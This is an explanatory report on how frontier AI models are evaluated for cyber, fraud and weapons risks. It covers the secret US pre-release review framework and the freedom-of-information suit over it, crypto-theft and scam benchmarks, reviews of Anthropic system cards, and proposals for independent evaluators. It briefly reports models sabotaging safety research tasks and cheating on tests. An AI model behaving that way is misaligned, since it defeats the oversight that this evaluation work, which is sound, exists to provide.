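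More than ten companies sent representatives to a closed meeting about it on 4 August. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials told them the voluntary tests would not include open-weight models for now. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House which criteria it used to evaluate models.

The senators also questioned the Commerce Department's earlier decision, in mid-June, to use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The order does not require a licence, but these cases suggest that a developer would take a big risk by ignoring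 the framework. Technical testing may not have mattered much in either decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, with little effect on the outcome.

In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. A small company planning a powerful model therefore could not read the rules that its biggest competitors had already discussed with the government.

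### The freedom-of-information case

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group argues that the administration set up the process without legal authority and is now choosing which companies can release their products. The government quickly sent 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse for information about software flaws.

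On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the 30 records, which come to 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Stated grounds for withholding |
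|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | national security, a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | internal deliberation and legal privilege |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | national security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

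The government wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". But the national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified part of it later, or the August account may have been wrong. Or the exemption may not apply, which would be for a court to decide. Bot Mutiny had found no such ruling by early November.

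According to the dates on the messages, officials were already clearing partners for early access to a covered model on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. This fits the account of GPT-5.6's release and suggests that the government worked out some of its rules while applying them.

Even if Protect Democracy got everything it asked for, the test itself would remain secret. The group asked for the rules of the process and the names of those taking part, and none of the four categories in its request covers the benchmark's tasks or a model's score. The framework might mention the threshold, but at seven pages it is too short to contain much of the test.

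### The centre in November 2026

By November the centre had its new name, CAISSI. The last two letters stand for "Super Intelligence", the term Trump ordered the executive branch to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

The centre had no permanent leader. The administration had removed one director in April after four days, and the next resigned in July, so the head of NIST was filling in. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for this year includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On either figure, the UK spends roughly $80 million to $90 million on its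 institute.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

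The Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad if "research" includes the July assessment of Kimi K3. In late October, Scale AI released its chemistry test DualChem through a partnership with the centre, which FedScoop describes as meant to help government agencies judge risk. But Scale published the DualChem results, so they do not replace the centre's own reports on American models.

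CAISSI's web page now says it will lead "unclassified evaluations" of risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. This would allow the NSA to run the classified ones. In principle the two could compare results, and the page says CAISSI should work with the intelligence agencies.

### Could the results help attackers?

The administration has published little of its reasoning. Hickok, who opposes the order, gives one argument for secrecy, which is that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A foreign intelligence service that saw the tasks might also learn which flaws the NSA knew about and which systems most worried it. Unlike outside evaluators, the NSA could include undisclosed flaws or a faithful copy of a military network. If it has, its test may be better than any public one, and publishing the tasks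 would be reckless.

This is a good argument for hiding the tasks but a much weaker one for hiding the scores. OpenAI published GPT-6 Astra's score on Sandbox Bench, which relies mostly on undisclosed flaws. Attackers can learn from such a score that the model is strong, but they can already learn that from the UK institute's reports.

Timing is a better reason to keep some results secret. The framework gives defenders a head start, and announcing during those weeks that a new model can break into a common product would alert attackers before anyone had fixed the product. The benefit of secrecy fades once the fixes are out. The order sets no date after which officials should release an assessment, so results can easily stay secret after the reason for secrecy is gone.

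A secret threshold might also stop developers from training a model to score just below it. But a developer that takes part presumably learns whether each of its models is covered, and each answer reveals something about where the threshold is. Suppose that a developer knows only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width W on its own cyber tests. If it could always submit a model from the middle of the remaining range, then after n answers the uncertainty would be

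W / 2ⁿ

Five answers would narrow a 40-point range to 1.25 points. Real developers would learn more slowly, because they have few models to submit and their own tests won't match the NSA's exactly. Still, the large companies, which are best placed to exploit the threshold, would gradually learn roughly where it is, while academics, smaller developers and the public would learn nothing.

### Could models train on the test?

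It makes sense to keep a test private so that models can't learn its answers, since memorization probably helped GPT-6 Astra on the older version of ExploitBench.

Evaluators can prevent this without classifying anything. Scale keeps DualChem's questions private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar programme, in which NIST grades models on data that only it holds. The UK institute kept its Zero Energy network private while building it, then published the results with a description of the network's weaknesses.

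Classification adds some protection, since leaking a classified task is a crime and leaking a private company's question usually isn't. The NSA may also be able to run a model on its own secure computers, as NNSA did with Claude, so that the developer never sees the tasks. But only people with clearance can look for mistakes in a classified test. Even a well-guarded test can become too easy, as the private SRE-Bench did.

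### One agency as examiner and judge

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the models and that cleared agencies keep the final decision. Hickok adds that the order does not provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

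Combining the two roles is common in this field. The UK institute designs its own networks and runs models on them, and OpenAI sets its thresholds, builds many of its tests and decides whether its models have crossed a threshold. They differ from the NSA mainly in how much they disclose. The UK institute reported the configuration mistake on Zero Energy, and OpenAI reported the missing protections in its first browser test, so readers can discount those results.

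These examples also weaken the claim that errors go uncaught, because both organisations disclosed the problems in their own tests. The NSA has plenty of skilled staff and could catch such problems in private. The harder problem is an error that insiders don't notice, such as a threshold that misses a whole kind of attack.

Outside tests could reveal some of these errors, but only if somebody can compare the two sets of results. Suppose 100 models should be covered, the NSA's test misses 10% of them, and public tests independently miss 20%. The public tests would then flag eight of the ten models that the NSA missed, and both would miss only two. In practice the tests probably share some weaknesses, so both would miss more than that. If the NSA published its verdicts, anyone could see the disagreements and ask which test was wrong. With the verdicts secret, the NSA can still compare its results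 with the public ones, but outside government only researchers who receive assessments could do so, and the order lets officials decide who receives them.

### What the public loses

Hickok compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes its criteria and outsiders can review the records. The Associated Press also points to government crash tests, whose data is public. The comparison is imperfect because details of how a model broke into a system could help attackers, while crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. It supports publishing a short verdict on a model more than publishing those details.

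The loss is smaller in the cyber field than it would be elsewhere. Since the order, the UK institute has kept testing American models and publishing results, including those from Zero Energy. It has close ties to British intelligence. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute's record is good evidence that an evaluator can have security expertise and still publish. Private evaluators such as Irregular also publish, and developers still report many of their own scores.

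Anyone with enough computing power can also test open-weight models, which the voluntary US tests exclude for now. The AI Security Institute planned to test Kimi K3 again once Moonshot had released the weights. Public evaluators can therefore test models that may never go through the classified process, including foreign ones whose developers have no reason to volunteer.

It is unclear how much the public used to learn from CAISI about American models. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. Even so, CAISI was an American public body with early access to the models and no product to sell. Developers have an interest in how their own models perform, and academics can usually test only the released version of a closed model, which refuses many of the requests needed to test for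 misuse. The UK institute tests American models with their safeguards turned off, but only with the developers' agreement, which it has no legal power to require.

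## Finance, where the records are private

Most financial secrets protect a firm's profits, a customer's privacy or an investigation, whereas governments classify weapon designs and some cyber tests to protect national security. Trading firms hide their strategies because rivals would copy them. Banks keep customers' accounts private, and government examiners' files on banks are confidential by law. Testing a model on old fraud records is safe, so if few such tests exist, danger is unlikely to be the reason.

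### Who knows which transactions are criminal

US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury Department under *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the current online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbids a bank and its staff to disclose such a report or anything that would reveal that one exists, and the eCFR applies the same ban to brokers. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, allows officials to disclose them only to fulfil their official duties (*Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports*, 2010). This secrecy keeps suspects from learning that a bank has noticed them, but it also prevents banks from giving their reports to outside evaluators.

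Even the full collection of reports would be a poor answer key for money laundering. Each report records a suspicion, so some of the people reported will be innocent, and launderers whom no bank noticed won't appear at all. A trial can settle whether a particular person was guilty, but most suspicions never reach court.

Fraud leaves better evidence, because victims usually notice that their money is gone. Their banks hold the complaints and payment records, while the messages that persuaded them to pay are often on a social media platform. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out that no platform publicly reports how common scams are. Companies do publish removals. Meta reported taking down 134 million pieces of scam content in part of a year, and Google reported taking down 415 million scam ads in 2024. But removals can rise because there are more scams or because the company is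 looking harder.

A platform's own records can also be wrong. Meta found that in 2023 it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid scam reports from users. An evaluator who treated those decisions as correct would have marked nearly all of the reported scams as harmless.

Regulators can sometimes combine private records. Horwitz and Tham reported for Reuters that a British regulator linked Meta's products to 54% of losses from payment scams in 2023. An academic with no power to demand records would have struggled to produce that figure.

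An exchange sees every order on its own market, and regulators can find out who placed the orders and compare several markets. To identify manipulation, regulators must still judge intent. A trader who places a large order and cancels it may be trying to mislead others or may have changed their mind, and the evidence is often in private messages.

Undetected crimes distort a measurement differently from the random marking errors in the earlier example of a trial. Let F be the number of real crimes and s the share that someone detects, so that

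recorded crimes = s × F

Suppose AI helps criminals commit 1,500 crimes instead of 1,000, but also makes their activity look more ordinary, so that the share of crimes recorded falls from 40% to 25%. Recorded crimes would then fall from 400 to 375, even though actual crime had risen by half. Giving an evaluator access to all of a bank's files would not fix this.

### Contracts that anyone can copy

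Smart contracts are an almost completely open part of finance. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and it can hold money and carry out trades or loans without a person involved. The code and transactions are public, so an evaluator can copy a contract, along with the ledger as it stood on a particular day, and let a model try to steal from the copy. A program scores the attempt, as in other cyber tests, but here it can also calculate the loss in dollars.

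Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this approach for SCONE-bench, published in December 2025. They built it through two research fellowship programmes, one of them Anthropic's. They collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed since 2020. A model had an hour per attempt and succeeded if it finished with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with. The researchers valued what it took at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

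OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes 117 serious flaws from 40 audits, which are expert reviews of a contract's code. Models have to find flaws, repair them, or use them to take money. On the last task GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. (At launch the figures were 72.2% and 31.9%, on a set of 120 flaws.)

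| Test | Thefts or flaws | Best result at taking funds | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 | 207 solved by ten models between them | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, only thefts after the models' training data ended | 34 | 19 solved by three models between them | $4.6 million |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | a subset of the 117 | 71.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | not given |
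| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 | none solved | none |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 | all solved by Claude Mythos Preview | $35 million |
| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 | score of 43.7% | $57.4 million |

Measuring thefts in dollars shows differences between models that a success rate misses. On one SCONE-bench contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, though both had "solved" it. But two contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million total, which leaves the other 17 with an average of about $22,000 each. Xiao and colleagues found that takings doubled roughly every 1.3 months over a year, but a model's place on that curve depends heavily on whether it could exploit those two contracts. They also found no meaningful link between how complex a theft was and how much it earned, which mostly depended on how much money the contract held.

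The big totals are also a poor guide to what a criminal would earn, because the tests contain only contracts with a known flaw. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the top agent took its $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $480 for all 200, a return of roughly $120,000 per dollar spent. Xiao and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, all in simulation. It found two new flaws worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run, a return of $1.06 per dollar. GPT-5 is an older model than the one in *CyberChainBench*, but most of the difference must come from searching thousands of contracts that had nothing to steal.

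Even when code is public, a benchmark's answer key can be incomplete. EVMbench scores a model's search for flaws against the flaws that human auditors found. If the model reports a flaw that isn't on their list, OpenAI can't reliably tell whether it is real or a false alarm. The answer key also contained errors. Less than two weeks after the release, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reported that at least four flaws labelled as highly severe could not be exploited in practice.

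Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They noted that about 36 of the benchmark's 40 code collections dated from before August 2025, so models could have read the solutions in training. They collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026 and tried five AI agents on each. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts ended in a successful theft.

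That is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 stole money from 13 of 20 contracts dating from after its training data ended. Differences in set-up may explain much of the gap. SCONE-bench gave models the contract's code and balances, a million coins to start with (far more than most thieves have) and up to eight attempts. Peng and colleagues made their agents gather the information and prepare the funds themselves. So two groups with public data and automatic scoring still reached opposite conclusions about roughly the same generation of models.

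*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench with 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all of them and took $15 million more than the next-best model. Twelve cases are too few for a precise success rate, but they are enough to show that newer models have made the more reassuring March result out of date.

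None of the published scores comes with a comparable figure for people working without a model, which is also true of the UK institute's simulated networks. Humans had already carried out every theft in SCONE-bench, so skilled attackers clearly had some ability to commit such thefts.

The results also don't extend to finance in general, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or on stolen passwords and keys, and ordinary fraud relies heavily on both.

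### Scams

There is a lot of public evidence that scammers use AI, but much less on uplift, or how much AI adds to what they could do without it. In a September threat report, Meta (2026) described action against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. The operators evidently thought AI was worth using, but they might have run a network nearly as big with copied photographs and hired writers. A list of banned accounts has no control group of scams run without AI, so we cannot use it to measure how much difference AI made.

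Researchers could test how well a model writes scam messages by sending volunteers harmless messages, some written by the model and some by people, and comparing how many respond. The result would be a proxy, because clicking on a link is a much smaller step than sending a stranger your savings. Volunteers who know they are in a study may also be warier than usual, and the costliest scams build trust over weeks or months.

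Developers have begun to test models for this kind of persuasion. The scorecard in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) includes a test of social engineering, or manipulating people. The scores were 1.2 for GPT-5.5, 5.1 for Muse Spark 1.1, 7.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 13.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scorecard has no column for human scammers, so it can't show whether 13.7 is better or worse than a criminal could manage unaided.

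There is a further difficulty, which better data wouldn't remove. Uplift per attempt misses one way for a scammer to gain, which is to make more attempts. If B is the scammer's budget, c the cost of an attempt, p its chance of success and L the average loss, then

total losses = (B / c) × p × L

For fraud, cost matters at least as much as skill. Suppose a model's messages are as persuasive as a person's, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, but the model cuts the cost of an attempt from $10 to 10 cents. A budget of $10,000 then pays for 100,000 attempts instead of 1,000, which would produce about 1,000 victims instead of 10. A trial that compared the two sets of messages would correctly measure zero uplift per attempt. Actual losses would grow by less than a factor of 100, because the scammer would run out of good targets and platforms would block some of the bulk messages.

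### Market abuse and what regulators can see

Researchers who build a simulated market can see every order and know what they told each trading program to do, so they can find out whether the programs begin to manipulate prices or avoid competing with each other. They can't learn from the simulation alone whether this behaviour would be profitable in a real market, because they also invented the other traders and any surveillance.

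Studies of real markets have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) follows two groups of AI trading agents that one laboratory ran on open crypto markets. In the first, 3,505 agents traded users' real money for 21 days early in the year. The second ran from June to August, mostly with pretend money at live prices. Neither group showed skill at predicting the direction of prices, and the second lost money. These results are mildly reassuring about amateurs who hope to get rich by using a chatbot, but they are barely relevant to manipulation, because a manipulator makes money by moving the price and doesn't need to predict it.

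The laboratory could compile this record because it had the agents' logs. An exchange or regulator usually sees only orders, and may not know that an AI placed them. Financial authorities' monitoring of AI was at an early stage, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, received 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Only a few authorities collected data on whether AI systems were making firms trade in the same direction at once. Many collected reports of cyber incidents but found it hard to identify the ones that involved AI, and they didn't share a definition of AI.

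The survey was about banks and other firms using AI and only touched on criminals, although the Board had warned in 2024 that generative AI could increase fraud. It matters here because these authorities already have legal access to confidential records, but the records have no field for whether AI was involved. Giving outsiders access to the records wouldn't supply that information.

Another gap is that regulators' judgements are private. *DeXposure-Claw* (2026), a paper on AI agents that monitor risk in crypto finance, compares itself with two benchmarks and notes that neither scores whether an agent's decisions match a regulator's real priorities. Building such a test would require regulators to write down what they would have done, and much of that information is in private supervision files.

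### Fraud in developers' safety frameworks

At least one big developer has a threshold for financial misuse. In its first safety framework, Meta (2025) listed "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic cybersecurity outcomes it wanted to prevent. Meta's current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds extortion and gives automated money laundering as an example of a worrying ability. Meta originally asked whether a model could run a whole scam for much less than criminals charge on the black market. It now asks whether a model contributes substantially to scams at much lower cost, or in much less time, than is possible without frontier AI. Both versions consider cost, which is a better measure for fraud than uplift per attempt.

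Meta has not set a number for this threshold. For its two hacking outcomes, Meta rates a model as moderate risk or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of simple challenges in every category, with ten tries at each. For fraud, Meta says it will ask experts what holds scammers back, then design a test and a threshold for each obstacle. In July, Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, before safeguards, was high risk for cybersecurity as a whole. The summary scorecard behind that conclusion has five hacking tests and the one social engineering test.

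Other companies seem to prioritize other risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) puts CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks first among the risks the industry was starting to agree on.

Lower severity is probably the main reason. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats economic harm as severe only when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. If each victim lost $10,000, a scam would need 20 million victims to cause $200 billion in losses. Meta includes only harms that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or unable to be remedied. Everyday fraud fails most of these criteria, since criminals already commit it without AI and banks can sometimes recover the money. Meta evidently thinks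 fraud on a large enough scale would meet them.

Existing regulation is a weaker reason. Banks already have to look for suspicious payments, and fraud is illegal whatever tools the criminal uses, so a developer might reasonably leave the problem to banks and the authorities. But financial regulators mostly supervise financial firms, and they see a scam only when the money moves, after a model has written the message. The 2026 executive order gave the Treasury a role in testing AI models, but only for cyber capabilities.

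Secrecy explains why academics can build a test from records of crypto thefts but not from a bank's fraud files. It is a weaker explanation for why safety frameworks contain so little about fraud. Meta runs some of the platforms where scammers find their victims, so it has better records than almost any outside evaluator, but it still hasn't published a number for fraud.

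## What outside evaluators can check, and proposals to give them access

Academics cannot see Meta's scam records, and most outside reviewers of AI models have similarly limited access. They can read the developer's system card and sometimes try the released model with its filters on. Two reviews of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 show roughly how much a reviewer can learn this way.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's published evidence

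MCNAIR's September review covered only the judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers agreed that it probably hadn't. They could check whether the published evidence supported the conclusion and whether Anthropic had given the model a fair chance on its tests, but not the private evidence behind the decision.

They were most worried about how few experts had taken part in the red teaming. There may have been fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Suppose all three had found the model's help unimpressive. If a share p of all qualified chemists would have been alarmed by it, the chance of picking three who weren't is

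(1 − p)³

Even a unanimous panel of three experts could be in the minority among its colleagues. If 63% of experts in the field disagreed with the panel's view, three experts chosen at random would still all hold that view about 5% of the time. With ten experts, the chance of unanimity falls to 5% when only 26% of the field disagrees.

MCNAIR also thought one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, might have understated the model's ability. Human participants could spend two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50. Pricing a scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, MCNAIR estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. The estimate is rough, since those prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, before counting the processor. A bigger budget also helps only if the model can use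 it. MCNAIR asked Anthropic to show how the score changes with more computing power. This would settle the matter, because if the score had levelled off, the limit had not lowered it.

The reviewers wanted more experts and new automated tests, because Anthropic had apparently added no automated tests for CB-2 since May. They also wanted an outside assessor to see all the private data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but had disclosed no similar access for chemical and biological weapons.

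The other review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, covered the whole card and was not specifically about weapons. Simula is a Norwegian research institute, and its Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) has no connection with the similarly named American CAISSI. The centre compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. It found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data. It also found a worrying result under a reassuring headline. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks.

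Outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's internal software, its own evaluation methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar problems at the other companies and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than they did about test contamination and competitors' models. Simula called for better transparency, evaluation and safety reporting across the industry.

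Simula also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. A low score on the public version could therefore mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the safeguard is suppressing it. Outsiders couldn't test the models when Simula published its analysis, because Anthropic had already withdrawn both.

### The STREAM reporting standard

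Both reviews depended on what Anthropic chose to publish. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what developers should publish about chemical and biological question sets. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits, and settled on 28 criteria. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated grading, so about 22 or 23 apply to a typical test.

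A developer following the standard explains which threat a test concerns and gives a sample question. It states how many questions the test had, who wrote and graded them, and how often the graders agreed. It names the exact model version and the safeguards that were active, reports the uncertainty in the scores, and gives a human baseline or explains why there isn't one. It also describes any notable disagreement about the results and says how long staff had to interpret them before release.

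The most useful criterion may be the one about what a score would mean. In an invented example, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science student, would be strong evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the ability, and would lead to more tests. Setting this threshold beforehand prevents the developer from deciding that whatever score the model gets is safe.

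Some of these details could help an attacker. A developer can redact most of a sample question as long as readers can still judge its difficulty. The developer can also withhold other sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report.

The independent party would not have to repeat the whole test. Suppose a developer's graders mark 10% of answers wrongly. An assessor who re-marks k randomly chosen answers will find at least one mistake with probability

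1 − 0.9ᵏ

which passes 95% at k = 29. Thirty answers are too few to measure the error rate well, since three mistakes in 30 would be compatible with anything from about 2% to 27%. But they would expose a serious problem, and the developer could publish the count without revealing a single question. The assessor must know the right answers, of course. For biology, SecureBio's virologists could do it. For nuclear weapons it would have to be someone like NNSA's specialists, who already hold the secret details themselves and could contribute a short statement about which model they tested and against what baseline.

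McCaslin and colleagues complained in 2025 that many reports left out basic details of their methods. OpenAI, for example, had changed a public test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model, and outsiders can't follow such changes without good documentation. Later disclosures have been mixed. Anthropic published the time limits and token budget for its RNA test, so MCNAIR could object to them. But it gave no pass mark for the expert exercises it used to assess Mythos 5.2, and Scale's announcement of DualChem omitted the number of human participants.

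STREAM grades the reporting of tests rather than their quality, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, though readers could then see that it was useless. The first version also covers only question sets, while Anthropic's CB-2 decisions rest mostly on human experts. McCaslin and colleagues give some preliminary guidance on uplift studies but do not consider the standard sufficient for those or for red teaming.

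### Four ways to give outsiders access

Better reporting would not give a reviewer the secret facts needed to mark an answer. Two American proposals and two existing programmes could help with that, in different fields and to different degrees:

| Route | Who has the secret facts | Who has the model | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded research centres | cleared staff at the centres and agencies | the same people | how the government picks trusted partners | dependence on the government |
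| Government evaluators inside companies | any evaluators with the right clearance | the evaluators | whatever the final law requires | political pressure and a long wait |
| UK AI Security Institute | British security specialists who advise it | the institute, if the developer agrees | many results, with some details withheld | no power to demand access |
| NIST's test platform | the data's owner and NIST | NIST | scores by model and task | no classified data |

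In October, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors for the classified cyber test set up by the 2026 executive order. These centres are private or university-run bodies, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that work for a government agency under long-term contracts. The contracts restrict outside work, so the centres don't rely on money from the developers they would assess.

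That independence is the main attraction. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) criticizes AI safety claims for still resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That fairly describes much of the evidence on chemical and biological weapons, though "entirely" is too strong given the UK institute's work.

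Another layer of assessment takes time and money. The Federation replies that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This is more convincing for the buildings than for the staff, who presumably have other work and would have to finish each assessment within the order's 30-day window.

A harder problem is that the centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, praises such centres for both their alignment with government priorities and their objectivity. Those two qualities could conflict here, because the NSA is part of the department that would choose its assessors. Still, a second group of cleared experts would probably catch some mistakes, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

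The public would learn little about the models. The Federation wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, but the benchmark would stay classified. Hickok points out that even many security professionals at companies running critical infrastructure would not know how the models scored.

The same arrangement could work for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Livermore are federally funded research centres, and their staff know what a working weapon requires. But the Federation's October proposal names centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity.

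### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a bill that two Democrats and a Republican released as a discussion draft in early December, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use would be a big change, because companies usually publish a system card only when they release a model.

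*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal from November, also relies on examiners with full access to companies' facilities and models. It compares them to the federal examiners of big banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would help write a common scale of AI hazards, so specialists who know the secrets could influence the scale without visiting every company.

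Evaluators working inside a company could test the model but would not automatically know the correct answers. To mark a response about weapon design, they would need clearance and a secure place to work, which is why NNSA tested Claude on a Top Secret system. For biology or chemistry, where fewer of the facts are secret, access to the unfiltered model and the private test records could be enough. For instance, an evaluator inside the company could have told MCNAIR what the three chemistry experts thought.

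The other two major bills in Congress rely on private verifiers instead. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) defended this approach in June, arguing that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Under that draft, each large developer would have to retain at least one verifier licensed by the government's AI testing centre. Developers would have a reason to prefer lenient verifiers, though the centre could refuse to license the worst. Private firms would also need clearances before they could mark anything secret.

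The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. But the institute warns that a testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to test. Under the framework it was reviewing, a company could release its model if the agency missed the deadline. The American centre will probably miss deadlines unless Congress greatly increases its small budget.

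Government evaluators may also come under political pressure, which is already a worry at the American centre. A law could protect them by giving them fixed terms or requiring them to publish their verdicts. Private verifiers would be less exposed to political pressure but more exposed to commercial pressure, which is the original problem.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. In February, the UK institute estimated that the length of cyber task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued,

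2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

and models would be able to handle tasks about 14 times as long by the time evaluators arrived. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would start much sooner, but would have to be used without the new evaluators' evidence. Private audits may come first. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

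### The British institute and NIST's platform

The UK's AI Security Institute already has much of what the American proposals would create. It tests unfiltered models with help from British security specialists. It publishes many of its findings, and developers include others in their system cards.

The institute depends on developers' consent for access, so it might soften a report to avoid losing that access. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging, since developers have kept cooperating after the institute reported cheating and successful attacks by their models. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they wouldn't know if it had toned down a report.

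Its published work also covers cyberattacks much more than nuclear weapons. Britain has its own weapons scientists, who could grade a model's answers as NNSA's scientists do. If they have done so, the public knows even less about the results than about those of the American tests.

NIST (2026) describes a platform for testing AI models on unpublished data. The data's owner submits a dataset and a task, and NIST runs volunteers' models on it and publishes each score with its uncertainty. This lets the owner learn how leading models perform on the task.

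This could suit finance particularly well. A bank might be able to give NIST anonymised fraud records that it could never publish, and NIST could measure whether a model finds the criminal transactions or helps to disguise new ones. The bank still could not share suspicious activity reports, and the answers used to score the model would still omit undetected frauds.

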